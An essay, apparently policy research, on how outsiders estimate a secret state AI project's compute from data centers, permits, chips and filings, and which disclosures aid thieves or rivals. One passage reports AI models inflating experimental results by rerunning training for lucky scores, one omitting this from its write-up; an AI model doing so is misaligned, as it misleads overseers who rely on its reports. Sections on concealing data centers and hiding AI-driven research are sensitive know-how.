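A team that checks whether a new figure would expose a secret has to start from what outsiders can already see. They can see quite a lot of a large AI program, because it needs electricity, buildings and chips in quantities that few other activities need, and each leaves evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has used this evidence to identify 96 large data centers. It puts their combined capacity at 15.1 gigawatts for the computers alone and 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

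### Power and heat

AI computing is usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the figure nearer 150 megawatts. The computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, the largest by power that Epoch knows of, need 1,037 megawatts.

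Electricity on this scale normally arrives through a substation and overhead lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power. It describes buried lines to a large data center as unlikely at present. Some owners install gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection, but turbines are also visible and usually need permits. TechSpot reports that Epoch used turbine permits to help estimate the size of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

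The chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is generally outdoors or on the roof. Infrared images can show whether a site is running.

Anyone who obtained a site's electricity bill would still have to estimate the site's capacity, because a data center's average power draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity. An average draw of 700 megawatts could mean a capacity of anywhere from 875 to about 1,170 megawatts.

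### Permits and building work

American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, which owners often choose to match the site's peak demand. Applications for gas turbines can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Many local governments post these documents online.

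Builders often take less than two years to turn empty land into a working data center. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new roofs, though they are too coarse to show equipment. Outsiders may therefore get a year or more of warning before the data center starts running.

A state could exempt its own project from public permits, though it may not think to. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on data centers approved by local authorities in western China. One state-owned site in Xinjiang was to hold about 80,500 chips that American rules barred Nvidia from selling to China. The approvals showed what the planners wanted, but not whether the chips arrived.

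### Chips

Chips are easiest to follow at their source, because so few companies make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins memory and processor.

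An analyst can use a shortage of memory to estimate the maximum number of chips a company can make. Epoch AI did this for the Chinese technology company Huawei. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's total output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach about 11%. This limit would apply to a state project that depended on new Huawei chips even if the project hid its buildings.

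Finding out where the chips went is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

### Company accounts

AI companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus disclosed between $542 billion and $567 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure. The company also named its main suppliers and the chip families it uses, and reported a second-quarter computing bill of $5.6 billion.

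Anthropic amended the filing on November 10. The new version listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. A rival could learn more from this schedule than from the total, because it shows how fast the company has arranged to grow.

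Readers of a company's financial filings can greatly underestimate how much it is building if they look only at what it has bought. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

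Spending is also a poor guide to computing power. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the 300-megawatt Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts. The Memphis deal works out at $50 billion a year per gigawatt and the Amazon deal at as little as $2 billion. The comparison is rough, since Amazon may take years to supply the full five gigawatts, but an analyst who converted dollars into chips at a single price could be wrong by a factor of ten.

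A state AGI project would sell no shares and might make no such filing, but its suppliers might. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 1, disclosed the Memphis deal and the number of chips (more than 220,000) in its own prospectus. A government could reduce the risk of such disclosures by classifying the contract. Defense contractors already report revenue from secret work without naming the programs, although investors would still notice an extra $15 billion a year.

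The Memphis figures also provide a check on chip counts estimated from power. At 130 to 150 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, a 300-megawatt site should hold 200,000 to 231,000 chips of that generation. The disclosed number falls within this range.

### How Epoch AI gets from a picture to a number

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the work in enough detail for others to follow most of it:

1. Researchers find a site through news, company announcements, social media or databases. When the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the new buildings with an Amazon data center they knew in Indiana.
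2. They look for three things that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation.
3. They count the cooling units and measure or count the fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these into cooling capacity in megawatts.
4. They divide the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get *IT power*, the power available to the computers. Multiplying that by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole site.
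5. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They then divide IT power by the power per chip, after multiplying the latter by a factor that covers the rest of the server and the network. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, the factor is 1.74.
6. They convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's rated speed.

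Epoch checked the cooling model against a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Google's permit allowed for 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts by standard conversions, so the model's error was less than 1%.

This is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch has an official cooling figure for only two sites and adjusted the model using the same data it later compared the model with. Where Epoch had some other reference value, such as the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. Overall, Epoch estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

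The method works best when several sources agree. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and put a single building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because no building of that size could use so much power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has not published detailed instructions for reading the images, the step where this error occurred.

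The same approach works in China, though there are fewer documents to draw on. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Memphis, which has the most of any site Epoch tracks.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably ordinary sites below 100 megawatts, so a site's absence from the database is weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

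### A worked estimate

An outsider who knows a site's power can estimate the largest training run it could perform:

FLOP = (site power ÷ overhead ÷ power per chip) × chip speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. A 1-gigawatt site with an overhead factor of 1.2 has 833 megawatts for its computers. At 1.67 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, the site holds about 499,000 chips. If each chip is rated at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 35% of that, the site performs 4.4 × 10^20 operations a second. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run uses about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

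These inputs fit Nvidia's GB200 generation doing arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Epoch believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process about twice as fast. Its latest site data already use 8-bit speeds and include the full overhead of servers and networks, so they give a better estimate for current chips. An H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10^15 such operations a second. The table keeps the site at 1 gigawatt and the other assumptions unchanged, but fills it with the kinds of chips found at three real sites:

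| Chips like those at | H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (Nvidia) | 1,240 | 6.2 × 10^27 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 790 | 3.9 × 10^27 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 480 | 2.4 × 10^27 |

Nvidia's chips do 2.6 times as much computing as Huawei's with the same electricity, so an outsider who knows how much power a program uses but not which chips it runs can misjudge its computing by that factor for this reason alone.

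The remaining errors add up. Epoch's factor of 1.4 for power covers 80% of cases. Suppose that similar ranges for the other inputs are a factor of 1.5 for the type of chip, 1.4 for utilization (25% to 49%) and 2 for the length of the run (50 to 200 days). Multiplying all four gives 5.9, but that would require every error to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the usual method is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root:

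| Uncertain input | Its own error factor | Combined factor so far |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Type of chip | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Utilization | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Length of run | 2 | 2.5 |

The Abilene-style estimate of 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP therefore has a range of 2.4 × 10^27 to 1.6 × 10^28. Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity much more accurately than the size of any one run, because the run's length is the largest source of error and can't be seen in photographs.

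Analysts once estimated the American warhead stockpile to within 2%. If a project published its training compute, even as a range whose top was about three times its bottom, outsiders would learn more than they could work out from its buildings. That doesn't settle whether the figure would help a thief or a rival.

These estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months.

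### How well could a state hide?

Most research on hidden data centers concerns treaties, under which inspectors might have access to power companies or a country's airspace. Outsiders watching a secret state project would have satellites, public records and spies.

Whether outsiders can spot a data center depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably find an unconcealed 10-megawatt site, which holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on so small a building. A 1-megawatt site's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a 100-kilowatt data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container. They admit that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

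Their estimate is much less optimistic if the owner is trying to hide a site. In that case, they write, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly a tenth of the Abilene-style estimate. This would be enough for a serious program, but computing power alone would be unlikely to make it the world leader.

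A state could put the computers underground. Satellites can see the excavated earth, trucks and tunnel entrances, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some methods of finding underground construction can't distinguish a data center from other construction. The site would still have to release its heat, which would be harder to notice next to a factory or power station that already produces a lot. A military power supply would remove the grid connection that could reveal the site. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s.

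The seabed would hide the heat very well, but Teague and colleagues think it an unlikely choice and consider underground sites or disguised factories more likely. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate, faults would interrupt a run on 100,000 chips about every half hour, and technicians can't reach into a sealed steel capsule to reseat a cable. Building the site would also require some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which broadcast their positions.

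Scattering the chips over many small sites makes each one harder to notice. It also slows training, because the sites have to exchange data over long distances, and it gives outsiders more chances to find at least one site. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery, ten sites would all stay hidden about 35% of the time, and a hundred sites would almost never all stay hidden. But outsiders who found one site would still not know how many others there were.

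Chips that a state bought before anyone was watching leave no new purchases for outsiders to trace, but a stockpile falls behind as it ages. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, a stockpile that equals the record today will equal only about a tenth of it in two years.

The most detailed optimistic case is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million. In the supplement "Covert AI Projects", Larsen and colleagues expect such a project to advance slowly because it has only 0.25% of the world's computing power. They are optimistic that a hidden project would achieve little, but not about detecting one, since their figure of 500,000 is five times the top of Koopmanschap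 and Barten's range.

The argument depends on how much a hidden project could learn from everyone else. *AI 2040* proposes making all AI research public, which would give a hidden project the best published methods. Larsen and colleagues try to limit this by having the open projects improve mainly through more chips rather than better techniques. If a breakthrough in technique still happened, a hidden project might need only a small share of the world's chips.

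A state could rent part of a publicly known commercial data center and keep only its tenancy secret, so it may not need to hide a building. Outsiders would see the site grow in satellite images and attribute the growth to the company that owns it. Epoch often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. Its entry for the Omaha site, for example, lists Google DeepMind as the user with the note "speculative". The American government would find this easier than most governments would, because many of the largest sites are in the United States and belong to companies it already does business with.

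### What stays invisible

A photograph of a data center doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same site can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. If a 1-gigawatt site used a tenth of its capacity for one training run, the run would come to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 6 × 10^27 at full capacity, and the building would look the same. Outsiders can at least compare the revenue in Anthropic's accounts with its computing bill, which suggests how much work it does for customers. A state AGI project might have no customers, and so no revenue to compare.

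Outsiders also can't see how efficiently a project uses its chips. Two projects with identical power lines, permits and chip orders could differ tenfold in effective compute. This uncertainty may be larger than all the errors in the worked estimate combined. It grows with secrecy, because rivals can no longer assume that a project uses the methods in published papers.

None of this evidence shows what the models can do. Commercial companies usually sell their models, and competitors can test them the same day. Outsiders couldn't test the models of a state that used them only internally. Staff can leak or defect, and outsiders can also learn from their movements, but *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, suggests how a laboratory might hide those movements. Its data centers would remain as visible as before, but the laboratory would give most of its research to AI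 systems under a very small team and move the displaced researchers to other work, so that no one outside noticed a wave of departures.

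## Which facts about an AI program would help a thief or a rival?

Outsiders can estimate a state AGI project's computing power from its buildings, but they can't see how it trains its models or what those models can do. Before disclosing either, the project would have to work out whether the information would mainly help with copying, theft, attack or racing.

### Eleven facts, from least to most dangerous

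Nobody has measured how dangerous each kind of fact is, so the order in this table is a judgment.

| Fact | What it mainly helps | Who probably knows it already |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Racing | Suppliers and foreign intelligence services |
| Yearly spending | Racing | Budget officials, some legislators, large suppliers |
| Total compute | Racing | Anyone with satellite images, roughly |
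| Size of one training run | Racing, a little copying | Staff |
| Capability level | Racing, copying | Staff and perhaps spies, or everyone if the project sells its models |
| Detailed test results | Copying, racing, attack | Staff and outside testers |
| Failure cases | Attack | Staff, testers and some heavy users |
| Site locations | Attack, theft | Anyone with satellite images, for large sites |
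| Model design | Copying, use of stolen weights | Many researchers and engineers |
| Training recipe | Copying | Researchers, who may each know only a part |
| Weights | Theft | The few people and systems with access |

A program's existence, spending and total compute show a rival how seriously a government takes AI, but not how to build an AI system. Spending is also easy to misread. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments, while analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Anyone who took the first figure as the cost of the whole program would have badly underestimated DeepSeek.

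The size of one training run is more sensitive, because outsiders can only estimate it roughly. A rival that compared it with the model's test scores could tell whether the project had better methods or data.

A capability level shows which goals are within reach, and detailed results can also hint at the methods the project used. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's design from published test results. If a new model does far better than the last one at mathematics and programming but no better at history, a rival might guess that the gain came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

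A yearly count of failures would hardly help an attacker, but the exact wording that makes a model drop its safeguards would help anyone who can reach the model. Site locations are more sensitive than that wording because a project can often fix a faulty model but can't move a data center. This ranking is debatable, since satellite images already show the large sites. The most important detail to hide is which building holds the weights, which the images don't show.

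### What a thief needs

A model's weights are the product of everything that went into training it, so a thief who copied them would avoid the cost of training. A study of how to secure weights (RAND 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model, the thief would need only its design, which might be possible to work out from the weights, and computers to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

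Published totals would help the thief very little in reaching the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal AI secrets, most of them taken from the earlier study. They include stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery, planted job candidates, eavesdropping and compromised suppliers. None of them requires knowing how much a program spends or computes. Experts judged that several would work even for an amateur with $1,000, mainly because the defender's staff make mistakes.

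The largest operation RAND describes has about 1,000 specialists, up to $1 billion and several years to spend on one target. Only a few states could mount one, and they would save it for their highest priorities. A state AGI project would probably be near the top of a rival's list of targets as soon as the rival knew it existed. Publishing a total might move it higher, but its defenses would matter far more. Lists of suppliers, staff and office addresses deserve more caution than totals, because a thief could use them to find someone to bribe, impersonate or hack.

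Weights are easier to guard than techniques. They fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers, whereas a technique may be in documents, on laptops and in the memory of everyone who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing research into compartments, so that as few people as possible know all of it.

Whether weights are more dangerous than the training recipe depends on who gets them. Weights give a thief one working model immediately. A recipe can improve every model the thief trains, but only if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers. A terrorist group would gain much more from the weights, while a state with large data centers might prefer the recipe.

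### The Smyth Report criteria applied to AI

The 1945 rules for the Smyth Report offer another way to sort these facts. In applying them, the censors seem to have cleared a fact only if it was worth publishing and also met at least one of three conditions: it could be guessed, it was of no use in making a bomb, or 15 scientists could work it out within a year.

The case for publishing total compute is fairly strong. Nobody can understand the scale of an AI program without it, and outsiders can already estimate it, except for any part the project has hidden.

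Strictly applied, these rules would keep the capability level of a project's models secret, although it is plainly worth publishing and may be the fact that citizens most need. The guessing rule of 1945 depended on everyone knowing that the bomb had worked, as they did after Hiroshima. If a project used its models only internally, outside scientists would have no such evidence and couldn't reliably guess what the models could do. No team of 15 could find out by experiment either. The level also has some bearing on production, because it shows which goals are achievable.

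The rules don't fully cover failure cases. The wording that defeats a model's safeguards doesn't help anyone build a model, so an official who followed the rules literally could judge it harmless and publish it. Smyth and Tolman were mainly trying to prevent copying, and they had no reason to worry that published text would let a reader turn the bomb against its owners. An AI version of the rules would need a separate ban on details that help someone misuse or sabotage a model. It could still allow general descriptions, such as that a model sometimes cheats on tests, because every serious developer has seen this.

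A complete training recipe fails the rule for publication, just as the construction details of the bomb did. Its individual parts are harder to judge. Some of the most important techniques are so simple that, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they could leak through an overheard phone call. A small team might need only days to confirm such an idea but years to think of it. Because the rule is about discovery, an official has to estimate how long the team would take to think of the idea, which is very hard for someone who already knows it.

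### What could a small team find in a year now?

The limit of 15 people assumed that people did all the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that bears on whether that still makes sense. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing method. Researchers had recently published such a technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

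Sol and Fable 5 both failed. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A rival that relied on such agents would need skilled people to check their work.

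On this evidence, SDPO would have been worth protecting from an unaided AI agent in 2026. But Epoch tested only one technique, and newer models have already replaced the two it used. The computing budget of 3,000 GPU-hours was also small. A server with eight GPUs would use that in about 16 days, so a college laboratory with one server could repeat the attempt more than 20 times a year.

Other experiments suggest that AI helps a small team a lot when progress is quick to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. Those who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the same were true of all research, which one programming task can't establish, 15 people with the newer model would do the work of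 about 27 with the older one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train other models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. Public tests for these behaviors already existed, so the agents could check immediately whether a change had helped. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours.

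Officials could keep the old rule if they updated it by asking what 15 researchers would find in a year with a stated number of chips and the best AI models a rival could obtain. The answer would need a date, because a technique the team could not find this year might be easy to find next year. A secret method would then lose its protection as AI improved, and the project could review it regularly instead of hiding it for decades.

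### Knowing that it works and knowing how

In 1945, critics and defenders of the Smyth Report disagreed about whether a latecomer most needs the general picture or the details. AI has since provided some better evidence, including the case of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper without releasing the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, traces how other developers caught up.

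DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. Meta took 23 months to complete the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B. EleutherAI, an independent group, also set out to replicate GPT-3 but had not managed it by the time of Cottier's study. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B cost Meta about $6 million in compute, including failed attempts, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Even so, compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Secrecy about techniques was not a serious obstacle, because most were public.

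DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they mainly didn't know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how reliably larger models would improve. Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up other developers, ahead of donated compute and free software. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months longer to make the same discoveries, with a range of one to 18 months. These are one researcher's estimates, but they suggest that a capability announcement can help a well-equipped rival more than instructions do.

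OpenAI revealed less about its first reasoning model, o1, which it released in preview in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets rewards for success, and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

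DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, in January 2025, about four months later, and published both the weights and an account of the method. Moonshot, another Chinese company, also followed, announcing its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. But the four-month gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics early in 2024 and might have built R1 anyway. Its researchers could also use o1 and study its answers, which they couldn't have done with a model that a state kept secret.

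In 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* came closer to testing what agents can do when they know only that something works. The company asked 18 models to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The agents had no internet access and knew only that a better method existed. The best human result was 2,600 steps. Fable 5 reached 2,726 in nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human result.

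Fable 5 probably did so much better here than in Epoch's experiment because this task rewards many small improvements that an agent can test quickly. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect had no comparison group of agents unaware that a better method existed, so the experiment can't show how much that knowledge helped.

Knowing how a method works was not enough for the agents in Epoch's study to match its results either. Owen and Bye report that two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably memorized the SDPO paper. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. These results suggest that even a detailed disclosure doesn't save a rival all the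 work, though human specialists could presumably do better with the same paper.

Rivals are still catching up quickly in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best model with downloadable weights does about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. That gap doesn't show whether the followers copied techniques, learned from the closed models' answers or made the same discoveries independently.

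A project could test how useful a figure would be to outsiders before publishing it. It could set two groups of AI agents the same research problem and give them the same information, except that only one group would see the figure. If that group did no better than the other, the figure would probably be of little direct help to a small team. The experiment would not show whether a foreign government would respond to the figure by buying more chips.

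### Would publication make rivals race harder?

In the racing argument, a government learns that a rival's model has reached a new level and concludes that it has fallen behind and that the level is achievable. It spends more, and perhaps cuts safety testing to save time. The rival notices and does the same.

Facts published to calm a rival can also help it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the information a state must reveal to show it is keeping an agreement can also expose its weaknesses. For example, if a state AGI project proved that it had not yet begun a decisive training run, a rival might relax, but it might also see a chance to overtake the project or attack its data centers before the run started.

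Brendan Green and Austin Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), explain why states reveal some secret military capabilities. A state can gain influence by showing what it can do, but its rival may find a way to counter the capability. Revealing it makes more sense when the rival can do little in response, or when the state has other ways to do the same job. On this reasoning, a large lead in chips is a good candidate for disclosure, because a rival would need years to build the factories and data centers to match it. A simple new training technique is a poor candidate, because the rival could start using it within weeks.

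Daniel Kokotajlo once accepted the argument that announcements make rivals race harder. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he now argues that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a project announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about the work through spying and hacking, even if the American public does not. His main example is the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants the weights to stay protected, but he also wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists to be able to criticize the case that those systems are safe.

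The claim about spies is strongest for a rival such as China. It is weaker for smaller states and companies, which may have no source inside the project and would learn more from a public figure. A spy's report also doesn't always settle a budget dispute, because a leader may doubt it or be unable to show it to the officials who control the money, whereas anyone can quote a published score.

Kokotajlo's other claim, that rivals are already racing as hard as they can, would have been wrong in 2020. Google and DeepMind could have built something like GPT-3 but didn't make it a priority until OpenAI showed what it could do. The claim is more plausible now that governments and companies know AI matters, so another announcement of general progress would probably change less. News of a sudden jump could still lead a rival to move chips and researchers to a new approach. Publishing capability levels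 would therefore be safer on fixed dates and after a delay, when rivals' spies have probably already reported the jump but the public still doesn't know about it.

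## Can AI capabilities and test results be summarised in public figures?

A state AGI project that agreed to publish its models' capability level once a year would still have to choose which figure to publish. Training compute would be a poor substitute for a measure of capability. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Those models would have fallen below President Biden's 2023 reporting threshold, although they are far more capable than any model that existed in 2023.

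A capability figure can take several forms:

| Form | What readers learn | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard test | How often a model answers a fixed set of questions correctly | Which subjects improved, which can hint at the method |
| Length of task | How long a job the model can finish, measured by the time a person needs | Which work the project may soon automate |
| Composite index | The model's overall level on one scale | The rate of progress and the size of any lead |
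| Skill at predicting text | How strong the model is after the first stage of training | Where in training the gains came from, if readers also have an index |
| Threshold statement | Whether the model has one listed dangerous ability | That the model may be worth stealing |

### Test scores and task lengths

A score on a standard test is the easiest figure to publish, but it doesn't stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their results. A government that had promised in 2020 to publish an MMLU score every year would now be publishing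 nearly the same number each year.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of task a model can finish, defined as the time a skilled person would need rather than the time the model runs. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This measure has no maximum score, but testers have to keep finding longer tasks. In METR's latest review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

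Most people understand "a week of work" better than "62%", but they may take it too literally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work with lengths extrapolated from METR's measure. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which starts from scores on a different index. If the gap is real, a model rated at a 40-hour week from test results might reliably finish only tasks of about an hour in a laboratory's own research.

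### Composite indexes

A composite index combines many tests, so it can outlive any one of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI. It uses a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A model 20 points higher scores 88%, and one 40 points higher scores 98%. At that level the test can hardly distinguish good models from better ones, so harder tests determine where those models fall on the index. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that not every model has to take every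 test. A project could therefore retire old tests without breaking its yearly series.

Points on the index have no natural meaning, so readers need a comparison. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Other measures agree more on the direction of this change than on its size. Epoch AI finds a 90% acceleration in its index starting in April 2024, but a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths starting in October 2024.

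An index can reveal more than a project intends. Epoch has combined its index with data on training compute to estimate how much progress came from better software and how much from more computing. A rival could make the same estimate for a state AGI project that published its index score and training compute, or its actual and effective compute.

Dates can also reveal information. METR published a graph of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index, without naming the unreleased ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and guessed that each pair had started from the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year. The guess may be wrong, but a rival could make it just as easily.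 A project could prevent this by giving only the year of each score.

### Perplexity

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, or word fragment, in an enormous amount of text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, teach the model to reason at length, write working code and behave as an assistant. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining alone.

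To calculate it, testers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^loss

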